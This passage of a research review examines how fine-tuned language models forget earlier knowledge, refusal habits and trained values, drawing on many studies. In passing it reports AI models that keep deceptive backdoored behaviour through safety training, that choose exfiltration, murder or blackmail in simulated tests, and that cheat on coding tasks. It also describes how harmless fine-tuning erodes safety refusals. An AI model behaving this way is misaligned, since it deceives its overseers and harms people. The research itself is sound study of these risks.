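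An intervention gives better evidence that the conflict causes the loss. Yang and colleagues multiplied the two gradients weight by weight and froze every weight for which the product was negative, about half of them in this model. Training only the remaining weights taught the model 168 new answers, as many as ordinary training did, and the model forgot none of the old ones. However, the method used gradients from the same old questions that were used to test forgetting. With access to only some of those questions, it still reduced forgetting by 59.1% to 81.7%.

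Gradient products were much less useful to Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*. They worked mainly with OLMo, a family of language models whose original training text is public. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of 85 tasks, then measured how much worse each copy had become at predicting about 140,000 documents from the original training text. For the version with a billion weights, they compared the damage with four measures of how the new task related to each document:

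| Measure | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Overlap in wording | −0.049 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.021 |
| Document's gradient times the new task's gradient | 0.061 |
| Document's gradient times the total change in the weights | −0.003 |

None of these measures is useful in practice as a predictor. The last one applies the first-order rule to the whole fine-tuning run, and its failure is consistent with the failed forecasts of Su and Zhang.

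The two studies used gradients to predict different things. Yang and colleagues compared the top and bottom of a ranking within one exam and counted answers that changed from right to wrong. Jin and Ren looked for a relationship across 85 tasks and many kinds of documents, using small changes in how well the model predicted the text. Gradient conflict may identify which answers on a test are most likely to become wrong, but not explain the broader pattern across tasks and documents.

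### Some knowledge is fragile whatever comes next

The losses had a simple structure, although similarity did not explain them. Jin and Ren arranged them in a matrix, with a row for each new task and a column for each old document, and looked for a low-rank approximation, one built from a few simple patterns. The simplest version multiplies a strength for each task by a fragility for each document. A task of strength 2 would raise the prediction loss by 0.6 on a document of fragility 0.3, and by 0.2 on one of fragility 0.1. In this version, the same documents are always forgotten most, whatever the model learns.

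This single pattern explained more than half of the variation in the OLMo models, and three patterns together explained at least 69%. With the additional patterns, a document's losses can depend on the task, but in ways that are hard to interpret. For example, the OLMo model with 7 billion weights lost less on pages from the programming site Stack Overflow when it learned to summarise, and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks. Losses were more complicated in newer models, as three patterns explained over 88% of the variation in two older families, Pythia and MPT, but only about 65% in OLMo2.

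The structure makes forgetting partly predictable without any measure of similarity. Jin and Ren fine-tuned a model on a new task, measured the damage to 30 old examples, and estimated the damage to the rest from the effects of other tasks. They predicted which answers an instruction-trained OLMo would lose and scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of losses a method finds with the share of its predicted losses that are correct. On new tasks of a familiar kind, their best method scored 58.2 out of 100, compared with 6.4 for random guessing.

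A much simpler method, which adds a task's average effect to an example's average fragility, scored 55.8. A model trained to estimate the relation between tasks and examples from their text scored 55.5. Success in this test therefore depended mostly on how damaging the task was and how fragile the example was in general. The relation between the two added little, though it mattered more for MPT.

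Jin and Ren also mixed old examples back into training. Choosing the examples with the highest predicted losses usually protected old knowledge better than choosing at random, but choosing by gradient product did not.

### Facts about similar names

Similarity is a better predictor when researchers can control which representations overlap. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) first checked that learning new facts caused the loss of old ones. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on 8,000 questions whose answers it already knew and 8,000 whose answers it did not know. Accuracy on other known facts reached 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new answers. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

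The researchers then invented places, assigned each to a real country, and taught the model these facts. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both conditions. Learning a million facts about places with recombined names lowered its accuracy on old facts by 39 points, but with random identifiers the drop never exceeded 4 points, however many facts it learned.

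Two intermediate conditions replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of an identifier. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how closely the model's representations of the new names resembled those of real cities. The table shows the results of teaching the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Invented names | Average cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts |
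|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The losses follow the same order as the overlaps, which could be measured before training. This is the clearest evidence that overlap can predict which new facts will do more damage, although it covers only one type of fact and four kinds of name.

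Kaplan and colleagues explain the result by treating the model as an associative memory. Each subject, such as Milan, has a key k, which is its internal representation, and each possible answer has a direction u. The process has three steps:

1. The memory W is the sum of the products u kᵀ for all stored facts. To answer a question about subject h, the model computes a score u_y · W k_h for each answer y and gives the answer with the highest score.
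2. Training on a new fact about subject j adds η(u_new − ū) k_jᵀ to the memory. Here u_new is the direction of the new answer, and ū is the average direction of the answers the model currently expects, weighted by their probabilities.
3. The score of answer y for the old subject h therefore changes by

η [u_y · (u_new − ū)] × (k_j · k_h)

The factor in square brackets depends only on the answers. The last factor, the overlap between the keys, determines how much of the change reaches the old fact. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two keys overlap. If the keys were perpendicular, that score would not change, as in the linear model with one example per task.

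When a model learns many facts, their effects on an old fact partly cancel. The typical size of the remaining disturbance grows with the square root of S, the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones. The model forgets the old fact if the disturbance exceeds its margin m, the lead of the correct answer over the runner-up. With d for the number of dimensions in a key, the probability of forgetting falls as this ratio rises:

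m / (η √(S/d))

Facts the model holds more confidently should therefore be harder to lose, since twice the margin can withstand twice the disturbance. Kaplan and colleagues derived this prediction, but their main experiments varied the names and the number of new facts, not the model's confidence in the old ones. In Su and Zhang's experiments, facts with wide enough margins survived, which is consistent with the prediction.

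The formula fits the results only loosely. With the measured cosines as overlaps, a million random identifiers make S at least 200,000, because 0.45² is about 0.2. Ten thousand name-like places can make S at most 10,000, yet they caused more forgetting. The cosines may overstate the relevant overlap, because representations of unrelated words can have a high cosine if they share a common component. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative and use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting. The account also treats the keys as fixed, but the representations of known places drifted during training, and drifted further when the new names resembled real ones.

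Forgetting in these experiments keeps rising with overlap instead of peaking at intermediate similarity. Hiratani's formula predicts this when the required answers are unrelated, as they are for Bergadena and Milan. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan had already found a similar pattern for whole tasks in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023). In their simplified setting, fine-tuning did the most harm to the tasks closest to the fine-tuning data.

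### Tasks that share components

Different tasks may rely on some of the same parts of a language model. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this sharing predicts what the model loses. They used four models, with 124 million to 7 billion weights, and three kinds of task, each with two datasets: judging sentiment, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French.

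To find which internal connections mattered for a task, the researchers compared the model's activity on a normal input with its activity on an input whose crucial words they had masked. From this they estimated how much each connection contributed to the model's preference for the correct answer. They kept the 400 most important connections for each dataset and measured overlap as the share that two datasets had in common.

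Fine-tuning on one kind of task generally made the models worse at the others. Li and colleagues report that in every model, performance fell more when the two tasks shared more of their important connections, with a correlation of 0.5 in the smallest model, GPT-2. However, the figures they list for the largest, Llama-2-7B, give a correlation of about −0.3. Training Llama-2-7B on one set of questions cut performance on one translation dataset by 88%, although the two shared only 3.5% of their important connections. The same training cut performance on one sentiment dataset by 2%, with an overlap of 47%.

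Tasks of the same kind mostly helped each other, even though they also shared components. In Llama-3.2-1B, two datasets of the same kind shared 30% to 41% of their important connections, and two datasets of different kinds shared 20% to 35%. The ranges overlap, but the effects were opposite. Training on one set of questions nearly tripled the model's score on the other set, whereas training on sentiment always harmed translation. Shared components allow one task to affect another, but whether it helps or harms depends on what each task requires of those components, as with the gradient product for single examples.

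Li and colleagues then froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one of the tasks. In nine tests with two of the models, performance on the other task was 2.05% to 84.34% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. These percentages are relative to the score after ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much of the lost performance freezing recovered. For example, if ordinary fine-tuning had cut a score from 80 to 20, an 84% improvement would raise it to about 37, recovering less than a third of the loss.

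The improvement in every test supports the idea that changes to shared components cause some of the damage. But the only comparison was with ordinary fine-tuning, and freezing an equally large random set of components might also have helped, because it too would have limited how much the model could change.

### How far the model's outputs move

Some researchers predict forgetting from how much a model's behaviour changes on the new task, without comparing that task with anything the model learned earlier. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives output y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the probability after fine-tuning, the divergence for one prompt is

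Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The researchers average this over prompts from the new task. It is zero if fine-tuning has left the probabilities unchanged, and it is large if the new model has become much less likely to give the answers that the old one favoured.

Shenfeld and colleagues tried to explain why two kinds of fine-tuning cause different amounts of forgetting. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a reward favours the correct ones. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's scores on unrelated tests. Reinforcement learning mostly adjusts the probabilities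 of answers the model already gives, so it tends to change the model's outputs less.

The researchers compared predictors using a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to sort digits into odd and even. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured what it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each predictor explained.

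| Measure of change | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (Euclidean distance) | 0.55 |
| Total absolute weight change | 0.34 |

The researchers also worked out which correct labels would change the network's outputs least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the outputs the network learned mattered more than the training method. In their language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

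Other studies have found a weaker relationship. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation when models learned from one dataset, but often a negative one with another. It had only six runs for each combination of model and dataset, so these correlations are unreliable.

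Results from Kaplan and colleagues suggest that limiting the shift protects old knowledge. They penalized the model when its outputs on the training questions moved away from those of an earlier copy. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, penalizing changes to the weights left the loss near 10 points unless the penalty was strong enough to hinder learning. Such a penalty treats harmful and harmless weight changes of the same size alike.

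*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift in the model's behaviour on its original training data. Training the model to preserve its behaviour on such data greatly reduced forgetting, even when the model had generated the data itself, provided that it had enough capacity for both old and new material. Most of these experiments used very small models, with up to 46 million weights. Drift on old data is also nearly the same thing as forgetting, so it is a less surprising predictor than a shift in behaviour on the new task.

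The KL divergence is a single number for a whole training run, and developers can calculate it only after the model has begun to change. They can use it during training to tell that a model is likely to lose something, but not which facts or skills are at risk.

### How the model learned the earlier skill

Two models can learn the same skill equally well and then lose very different amounts of it in the same later training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) started with a Qwen model with 9 billion weights that could already solve about 95% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Sheikh trained copies of it on the model's own correct solutions to other problems, using the same number of updates for each copy. One copy, the "drilled" model, trained on 579 solutions about eight times each. Another trained once on each of 4,480 solutions. A third trained on the drilled model's problems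 just as often, but with a different correct solution each time.

All three models then trained on material that did not teach them to solve mathematics problems. The mildest training was one pass through a set of everyday instructions. Two harsher versions were short but used three times the learning rate, one with the same kind of instructions and the other with puzzles in which answers without reasoning were rewarded. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved when Sheikh made it begin with reasoning.

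| Earlier training | Before later training | After one pass of instructions | After harsher instructions | After answer-only puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same solutions repeated | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Each solution once | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Same problems, new solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The damage came from repeating the same texts. Sheikh tested the same skill after the same later training in each comparison, so similarity between the tasks as people would describe them cannot explain the differences. The small number of problems cannot explain them either, because the model with new solutions to those problems was unharmed. The effect had the same direction in further runs and in other models, but its size varied considerably. With harsher instructions, the drilled models lost 12.6 to 61.1 points more than the models that had used each solution once.

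Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the drilled model's accuracy. Mixing a few of the original solutions into a gentler form of the later training, at 6.25% of each batch, almost eliminated the difference between the drilled and once-trained models.

Repetition had changed the model's outputs before the later training began. The drilled model gave each word or word fragment in the original model's solutions a probability about 10% lower on average, although its accuracy had not fallen. To see whether this shift caused the fragility, Sheikh trained another model on solutions that concentrated on the original model's most likely choices, without repeating any solution. Its outputs shifted about three-quarters as much as the drilled model's, yet it was no more fragile than the once-trained model. This suggests that a large shift while learning a skill need not leave that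 skill vulnerable to later training. The result does not contradict that of Shenfeld and colleagues, who used output shift to predict the loss of older abilities.

The once-trained model's results are what we would expect if unrelated skills persist by default. But it could solve these problems before any fine-tuning, so its success may have come more from the original training than from the solutions it studied. Sheikh also taught the models to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which the original model could not do within a fixed length limit. The drilled model learned to solve 37.9% of the problems and the once-trained model 66.3%, but the harsher instruction training wiped out the skill in every model, including the one that had trained on new solutions each time. A trait that a model acquires only during fine-tuning may be more like this multiplication skill than like the mathematics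 it already knew.

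## Language models: whether refusal habits and installed values survive unrelated training

Refusal habits are a practical test of whether traits persist by default. Near the end of training, developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests, and other people may then fine-tune it for work unrelated to refusing. If unrelated tasks changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, as random directions in a large network are, the refusals should survive almost intact.

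### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, varied how closely the safety training resembled the later training. They taught Llama-2-7B, a model with no safety training, to follow instructions, and mixed in harmful requests paired with refusals. Some copies trained on all 7,774 pairs, and others on a selection of 5,000 or 1,000.

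The researchers made these selections by comparing the model's internal representation of each refusal with those of the examples in the later task. They built one set from the refusals with the highest average cosine similarity to those examples, one from the refusals with the lowest, and one from refusals chosen at random. One later task was Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions with answers, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy. The other was summarising about 16,000 chat-style dialogues. The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that an automatic classifier judged unsafe.

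| Refusals in the safety training | Before later training | After Alpaca | After dialogue summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 most similar | 7.00% | 44.67% | 39.00% |
| 5,000 random | 6.67% | 41.33% | 36.67% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.67% | 39.67% | 35.67% |
| All 7,774 | 3.33% | 32.33% | 29.67% |
| None | 63.33% | 55.33% | 55.67% |

Among the sets of 5,000, the refusals that most resembled the later task were the most fragile, as Hsiung and colleagues had predicted. But using the least similar set instead lowered the final score by only 5.0 points after Alpaca and 3.3 points after summarising. The score still rose by 33 points in one case and 29 in the other, so most of the damage came from something that this measure of similarity does not capture.

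The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Each percentage is based on 300 test requests, so the 5-point gap after Alpaca is a difference of 15 answers, which could occur by chance between two equally safe models. However, the model with the least similar refusals had a lower score than the one with the most similar refusals in all 24 comparisons on harmless tasks. These covered four models, two amounts of safety data and, for Llama-2-7B, later training with and without added defences. They are not 24 independent tests, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

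The paper's headline difference of 10.33 points appears twice in the results. The first is from Alpaca training with safety examples mixed in as a defence, where the scores were 27.67% and 17.33%. The second is from a model with 13 billion weights that learned to summarise without any defence, where the scores were 80.33% and 70.00%. But more than half of that second gap already existed before the summarisation training, when the version with the similar refusals was less safe, at 16.67% compared with 10.33%. A small Gemma model whose safety training included only 1,000 refusals showed a larger gap of 20 points after learning to summarise.

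With 1,000 refusals, the scores for Llama-2-7B did not follow the expected order. After training on Alpaca, the model scored 48.33% with the most similar set of refusals, 56.33% with the random set and 45.33% with the least similar set. The random set's score should have fallen between the other two, so chance or some other property of the examples had a larger effect than similarity. At 56.33%, the model was no safer than one trained without any refusals.

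The design also kept the range of similarity narrow. The 5,000 most similar and the 5,000 least similar of the 7,774 refusals share 2,226, almost half of each set. The sets of 1,000 do not overlap, but for Llama-2-7B the gaps between them, 3.0 and 7.3 points, were not consistently larger than those between the sets of 5,000. Every set consisted entirely of refusals, and the later tasks were about other things. The experiment therefore compares degrees of dissimilarity and cannot show whether forgetting peaks at an intermediate level of similarity.

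The amount of safety training mattered more than its similarity to the later tasks. Training on the full set left Llama-2-7B safer after both tasks than training on any selection of 5,000 did, even though the full set includes the refusals most similar to those tasks.

### Drift in an untreated model

Harmless training also changes a model that never learned to refuse. In the last row of the table, the share of unsafe answers fell from 63.33% to about 55%. To find how much of the effect of safety training disappeared, we therefore have to compare the treated model with an untreated one that has had the same later training:

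share lost = 1 − (gap between the two models after later training) / (gap before it)

For the least similar refusals, the gap fell from 56.7 points before later training to 15.7 points after training on Alpaca, a loss of 72% of the effect. Without accounting for the untreated model's drift, the loss would appear to be only 58%. For the most similar refusals, the loss was 81%. After training on summarising, the loss was 65% for the least similar refusals and 70% for the most similar.

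Drift can also make a loss look larger than it is. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied models' tendency to change an answer because of a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training reduces this tendency by teaching a model to answer the same way with and without the hint. They applied four versions of this training to a 2-billion-weight Gemma model and an 8-billion-weight Llama model, then fine-tuned each resulting model for 125 steps on harmless instructions.

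Every model became more likely to follow hints after the harmless training, including the untreated Gemma, so the increase in treated models is not necessarily a relapse. One treated version of Gemma followed wrong hints on 24.1% of the questions it could otherwise answer before this training and on 33.0% after it, while the rate for the untreated Gemma rose from 49.0% to 58.9%. The table shows how much of each method's improvement disappeared, with and without an adjustment for the rise in the untreated model. A negative number means that hint following rose less in the treated model than in the untreated one.

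| What consistency training matched | Gemma: share lost | Gemma: adjusted | Llama: share lost | Llama: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 19% | −8% | 67% | −7% |
| Internal activations | 36% | −4% | 62% | 16% |
| Attention patterns | 45% | 3% | 54% | 3% |
| Answer rates, by reinforcement learning | 27% | 2% | 29% | 1% |

After the adjustment, none of the losses in Gemma exceeds the variation between training runs. The 16% loss in Llama appeared in every run, but its confidence interval includes zero. Gupta and colleagues had not planned this adjustment, and the intervals are wide, so a moderate loss remains possible.

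The adjustment also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or odds. With reinforcement learning, the treated Llama model's rate of following hints rose by 15.0 points, from 4.2% to 19.2%, and the untreated model's rose by 14.4 points. But the treated model's odds of following hints grew more than fivefold, while the untreated model's nearly doubled. For a rare but dangerous behaviour, the change in odds may matter more.

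The improvement did not last as well for kinds of hints that consistency training had not included. On these, two of the Gemma versions lost 42% and 50% of their improvement even after the adjustment, although the initial improvement was small. A trait may therefore fade sooner in situations its training did not cover directly.

### Installed values and the model's own answers

Some installed traits survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported deceptive behaviour that persisted through safety training. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy used later training that was harmless and unrelated to the installed values.

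They used two versions of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, that Chloe Li and colleagues had released with their work on Model-Spec Midtraining. This method teaches a model a written specification of how it should think and behave, in this case a philosophy centred on impermanence. The model first trains on synthetic documents about the specification, then on example answers that Anthropic's model Claude wrote to apply it. One version had gone through both stages, and the other had trained only on the example answers.

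The specification should make a model less likely to harm others in its own interest. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this in simulated scenarios and averaged the rates of murder and exfiltration. The original Qwen3-32B averaged about 40% to 46%, while the version trained only on example answers averaged about 10%.

They then trained both versions on generic instructions, with reasoning and answers that Qwen3-32B itself had written. At the worst point, the version without document training had lost 88% of its difference from the original model, compared with 39% for the version with document training. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the error bars cover only randomness in the tests.

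The cause of the gap between 88% and 39% is unclear, because the version with document training had received both more training on the specification and a different kind of training. An equal amount of extra training on example answers might have given similar protection.

### Unrelated topics, related answers

The later data in the wash-out experiment were unrelated to impermanence or misconduct, but they still came from a model without the installed values. Training on them may have pulled the model back to its earlier way of answering. The loss function shows how this could happen. With π₀ and π again standing for the answer probabilities of the original and current models, the average loss on the original model's answers to a prompt is

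−Σ π₀(y|x) log π(y|x) = constant + KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The constant does not depend on the current model. The second term is the KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting. Training on the original model's answers therefore reduces the current model's distance from the original on those prompts. An untreated model has almost nothing to learn from this data because it already gives these answers with the right probabilities, but a model with installed values has something to learn if installing them changed its answers to generic prompts.

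In this experiment, installing the values by training only on example answers also lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 70% to 46%. The score recovered during the later training as the installed behaviour faded. We would expect this if the same changes to the weights had caused both effects, although the two could also have changed separately.

Restoring the old way of answering need not erase the values. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to generic prompts into the specification training from the start, the model scored 69% on GPQA and had a misconduct rate of 4%. When generic answers from Qwen came after the specification training, the model scored 71% on GPQA, but its misconduct rate was 41%, about the same as the original model's. The second result comes from an earlier run that differed in other ways, so the exact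 difference is uncertain, but we would expect some forgetting once training no longer includes examples of the trait.

A better test of this explanation would use the same later prompts with answers from different models. De la Fuente and Conmy replaced Qwen's answers with Claude's in the mixed training, and misconduct stayed near zero with either set. However, that training included examples of the trait throughout, so the result does not show which answers would erode the trait more if they came later.

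How much the installed behaviour eroded also seemed to depend on which weights later training changed. It eroded more when training kept adjusting the LoRA adapter that held the behaviour than when training used a new adapter or adjusted all the weights. Most of these comparisons used one run and gentle training, so they are only suggestive.

The form of the later answers may also explain much of the damage in the experiments by Hsiung and colleagues. Alpaca's topics are unrelated to refusal, but its thousands of examples train a model to answer requests directly. Refusals also begin with a request but call for a different response, and in Hiratani's analysis, forgetting was greatest when tasks had similar inputs but different outputs.

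If this explanation is correct, training on Alpaca should do more harm than training on summarising dialogues, which looks less like responding to a request. For the models that had trained on 5,000 refusals, this holds in three of the four base models once we subtract the drift of an untreated model. The adjustment matters most for the model with 13 billion weights. With the least similar refusals, Alpaca removed about 98% of the effect of its safety training, and summarising removed about 75%. Its unadjusted score was nevertheless worse after summarising (70.00%, against 85.00% for the untreated model) than after Alpaca (48.67%, against 49.67%). This is only weak support, because Alpaca also has more than three times as many examples.

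### Values taught through documents

Training on documents before instruction training has become a common way to try to give models durable values. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this method in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model could follow the Charter, a set of rules for checking each crew's qualifications and then favouring crews with fewer recent assignments, or it could follow a motivation called Coin and always choose the cheapest crew.

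The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion weights. It trained in three stages:

1. It read 190 million tokens (words or word fragments) of synthetic documents about dispatchers who follow one of the two motivations, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text.
2. It trained on 100 million tokens of generic instructions.
3. It trained on 8,192 examples of assigning crews in which the Charter and Coin led to the same choice.

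The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two motivations led to different choices. A model that had read about the Charter followed it 90% of the time, and one that had read about Coin chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents still influenced the models' choices after a large amount of unrelated training. However, the third stage's examples were consistent with both motivations, so that stage may have strengthened a motivation that the second had weakened.

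The result changed when 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) showed a choice that favoured the opposite motivation. The Charter model then followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the Coin model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. These 164 examples were related to the earlier training, because they required different answers in the situations the documents described. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motivations, so they did nothing to counteract the 164.

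Unrelated training may therefore leave a value in place without making it more resistant to later conflicting data. Without the conflicting examples, the Charter model followed the Charter even as the approved crew became more expensive. Adding those examples also made its preference for that crew fall sharply as the price rose. Its answers in conversation hardly changed, and it still described and endorsed the Charter.

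In another experiment, the researchers gave the models clear examples of Charter-following in the third stage, but these demonstrated only five of the Charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air then followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the Charter. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. When the documents described these two clauses without giving worked examples, the benefit shrank in both models.

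An experiment with an invented programming language measured erosion more directly. Models learned eight rules of "Python 4" from documents and then trained on programs that demonstrated four of them. As this training went on, the models used those four rules more and the other four less. The later training concerned the same language and was not designed to teach anything against the missing rules. Closely related training therefore harmed the earlier learning it left out, much as the near rule did in the experiment by Holton and colleagues.

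The training method also mattered. When Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma model on supervised examples in which both motivations led to the same choice, the model followed the Charter at a rate 34 points higher if it had read about it. When they used reinforcement learning and the model did not write out its reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. A model that did write out its reasoning sometimes quoted the Charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

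Other studies disagree about how long the effects of training on documents last. Baines and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic found that benefits from documents about a model's principles could persist through reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear when models were later trained to reason. The studies used different documents, models and tests, so similarity between the training stages is only one of several possible explanations for the disagreement.

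### Traits reinforced by reward

Researchers can also reward a trait directly. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic conversations that called for traits such as honesty, fairness and willingness to accept correction. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard material. The resulting model scored 0.607 on a test of these traits, compared with 0.406 for a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on standard material alone.

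A trait can therefore develop alongside a much larger amount of other training. This is different from surviving later training, because the model was rewarded for the trait throughout. It resembles the successful mixed training by de la Fuente and Conmy, which also included examples of the trait from start to finish.

To test whether the rewarded traits persist, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They did the same with a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. This fine-tuning opposes the rewarded traits rather than being unrelated to them, but the tests covered other subjects as well as medicine. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

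| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after rewards for beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional (medical) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

In the model without reinforcement learning, performance fell about as much on other subjects as on medicine, so the subject of the later training poorly predicted which good behaviour would be lost. The model that had first been rewarded for beneficial traits still became worse at medical questions but kept more of its good behaviour on other subjects.

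These results do not show that the rewards for beneficial traits caused the difference. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so any large amount of reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the evidence on persistence as preliminary.

In another of their experiments, the conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour were only about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. If a model uses the same features for good behaviour in many subjects, training in one subject can strengthen that behaviour in others, and the medical fine-tuning suggests that such training can also weaken it.

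### Which stage sets a model's values

Full training pipelines offer another test, because each stage may preserve or replace the values that earlier stages produced. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights through supervised fine-tuning on instructions and then preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. At many points during training, they asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and another language model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

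Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

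WildChat and Alpaca are meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views. But about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, and the models moved in the same directions. Training with an unrelated purpose can therefore change a model's values if the examples express values. Alpaca's agreeable tone may also be relevant to the loss of refusals in the experiments by Hsiung and colleagues.

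Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed the answers less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, but some were substantial. Training with one method, SimPO, raised the probability of a supportive answer about climate change by 0.27, a larger change than training on Alpaca produced in answers about immigration.

The researchers explain the general stability by the small difference in values between the better and worse answers in each pair, which mostly differed in style. The mathematics of one common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), shows why this matters. The gradient of its loss for one pair is

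−β s [∇ log π(better answer) − ∇ log π(worse answer)]

where β is a positive setting and s is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers. If both answers express the same view, the parts of the two gradients that would strengthen that view largely cancel. Supervised fine-tuning has no worse answer to subtract, so it reinforces everything in the text, including any values it happens to express.

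To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues created pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answer was treated as better, DPO shifted the small Llama model's answers on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO shifted them by 0.15. PPO left them almost unchanged, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. When the researchers weakened this penalty, the answers changed more. How well the earlier values survived the second stage therefore depended on the data and the method.

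Gemini, Google's family of large commercial models, shows a similar pattern. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reported that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) combined with supervised fine-tuning. Later stages such as reinforcement learning seem to contribute less. The researchers reached this conclusion by applying Gemini's supervised fine-tuning to a model that had only been pretrained. The result surprised them, and they caution that it may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

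Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* found that removing the supervised fine-tuning examples that display an unwanted trait often works poorly as a way to prevent it. The post examines traits in Gemini after supervised fine-tuning, including negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. It considers seven possible explanations for why filtering fails. Checking whether training examples visibly display a trait may therefore not be enough to tell whether the training will affect it.

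## Traits that stop showing but remain inside the model

A behavioural test samples a model's answers and counts how many show a trait. The count can fall to zero even if later training has only made other answers more likely. Suppose a model gives two answers equal scores, so each appears half the time, and later training raises the second answer's score by 7. The first answer's probability falls to 1/(1 + e⁷), about 0.09%, so it will probably not appear in 100 samples. But the model may still have everything it used to produce that answer, and lowering the second answer's score by 7 would restore the first answer's original probability.

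A trait is suppressed when it no longer appears in a model's outputs but the features behind it remain, and removed when those features are gone too. Wash-out experiments, such as the one in which training on generic instructions eliminated up to 88% of an installed effect, usually measure only behaviour, so they may overstate how much the training removed. The kind of similarity between tasks that predicts suppression also need not predict removal.

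### Lost performance that returns quickly

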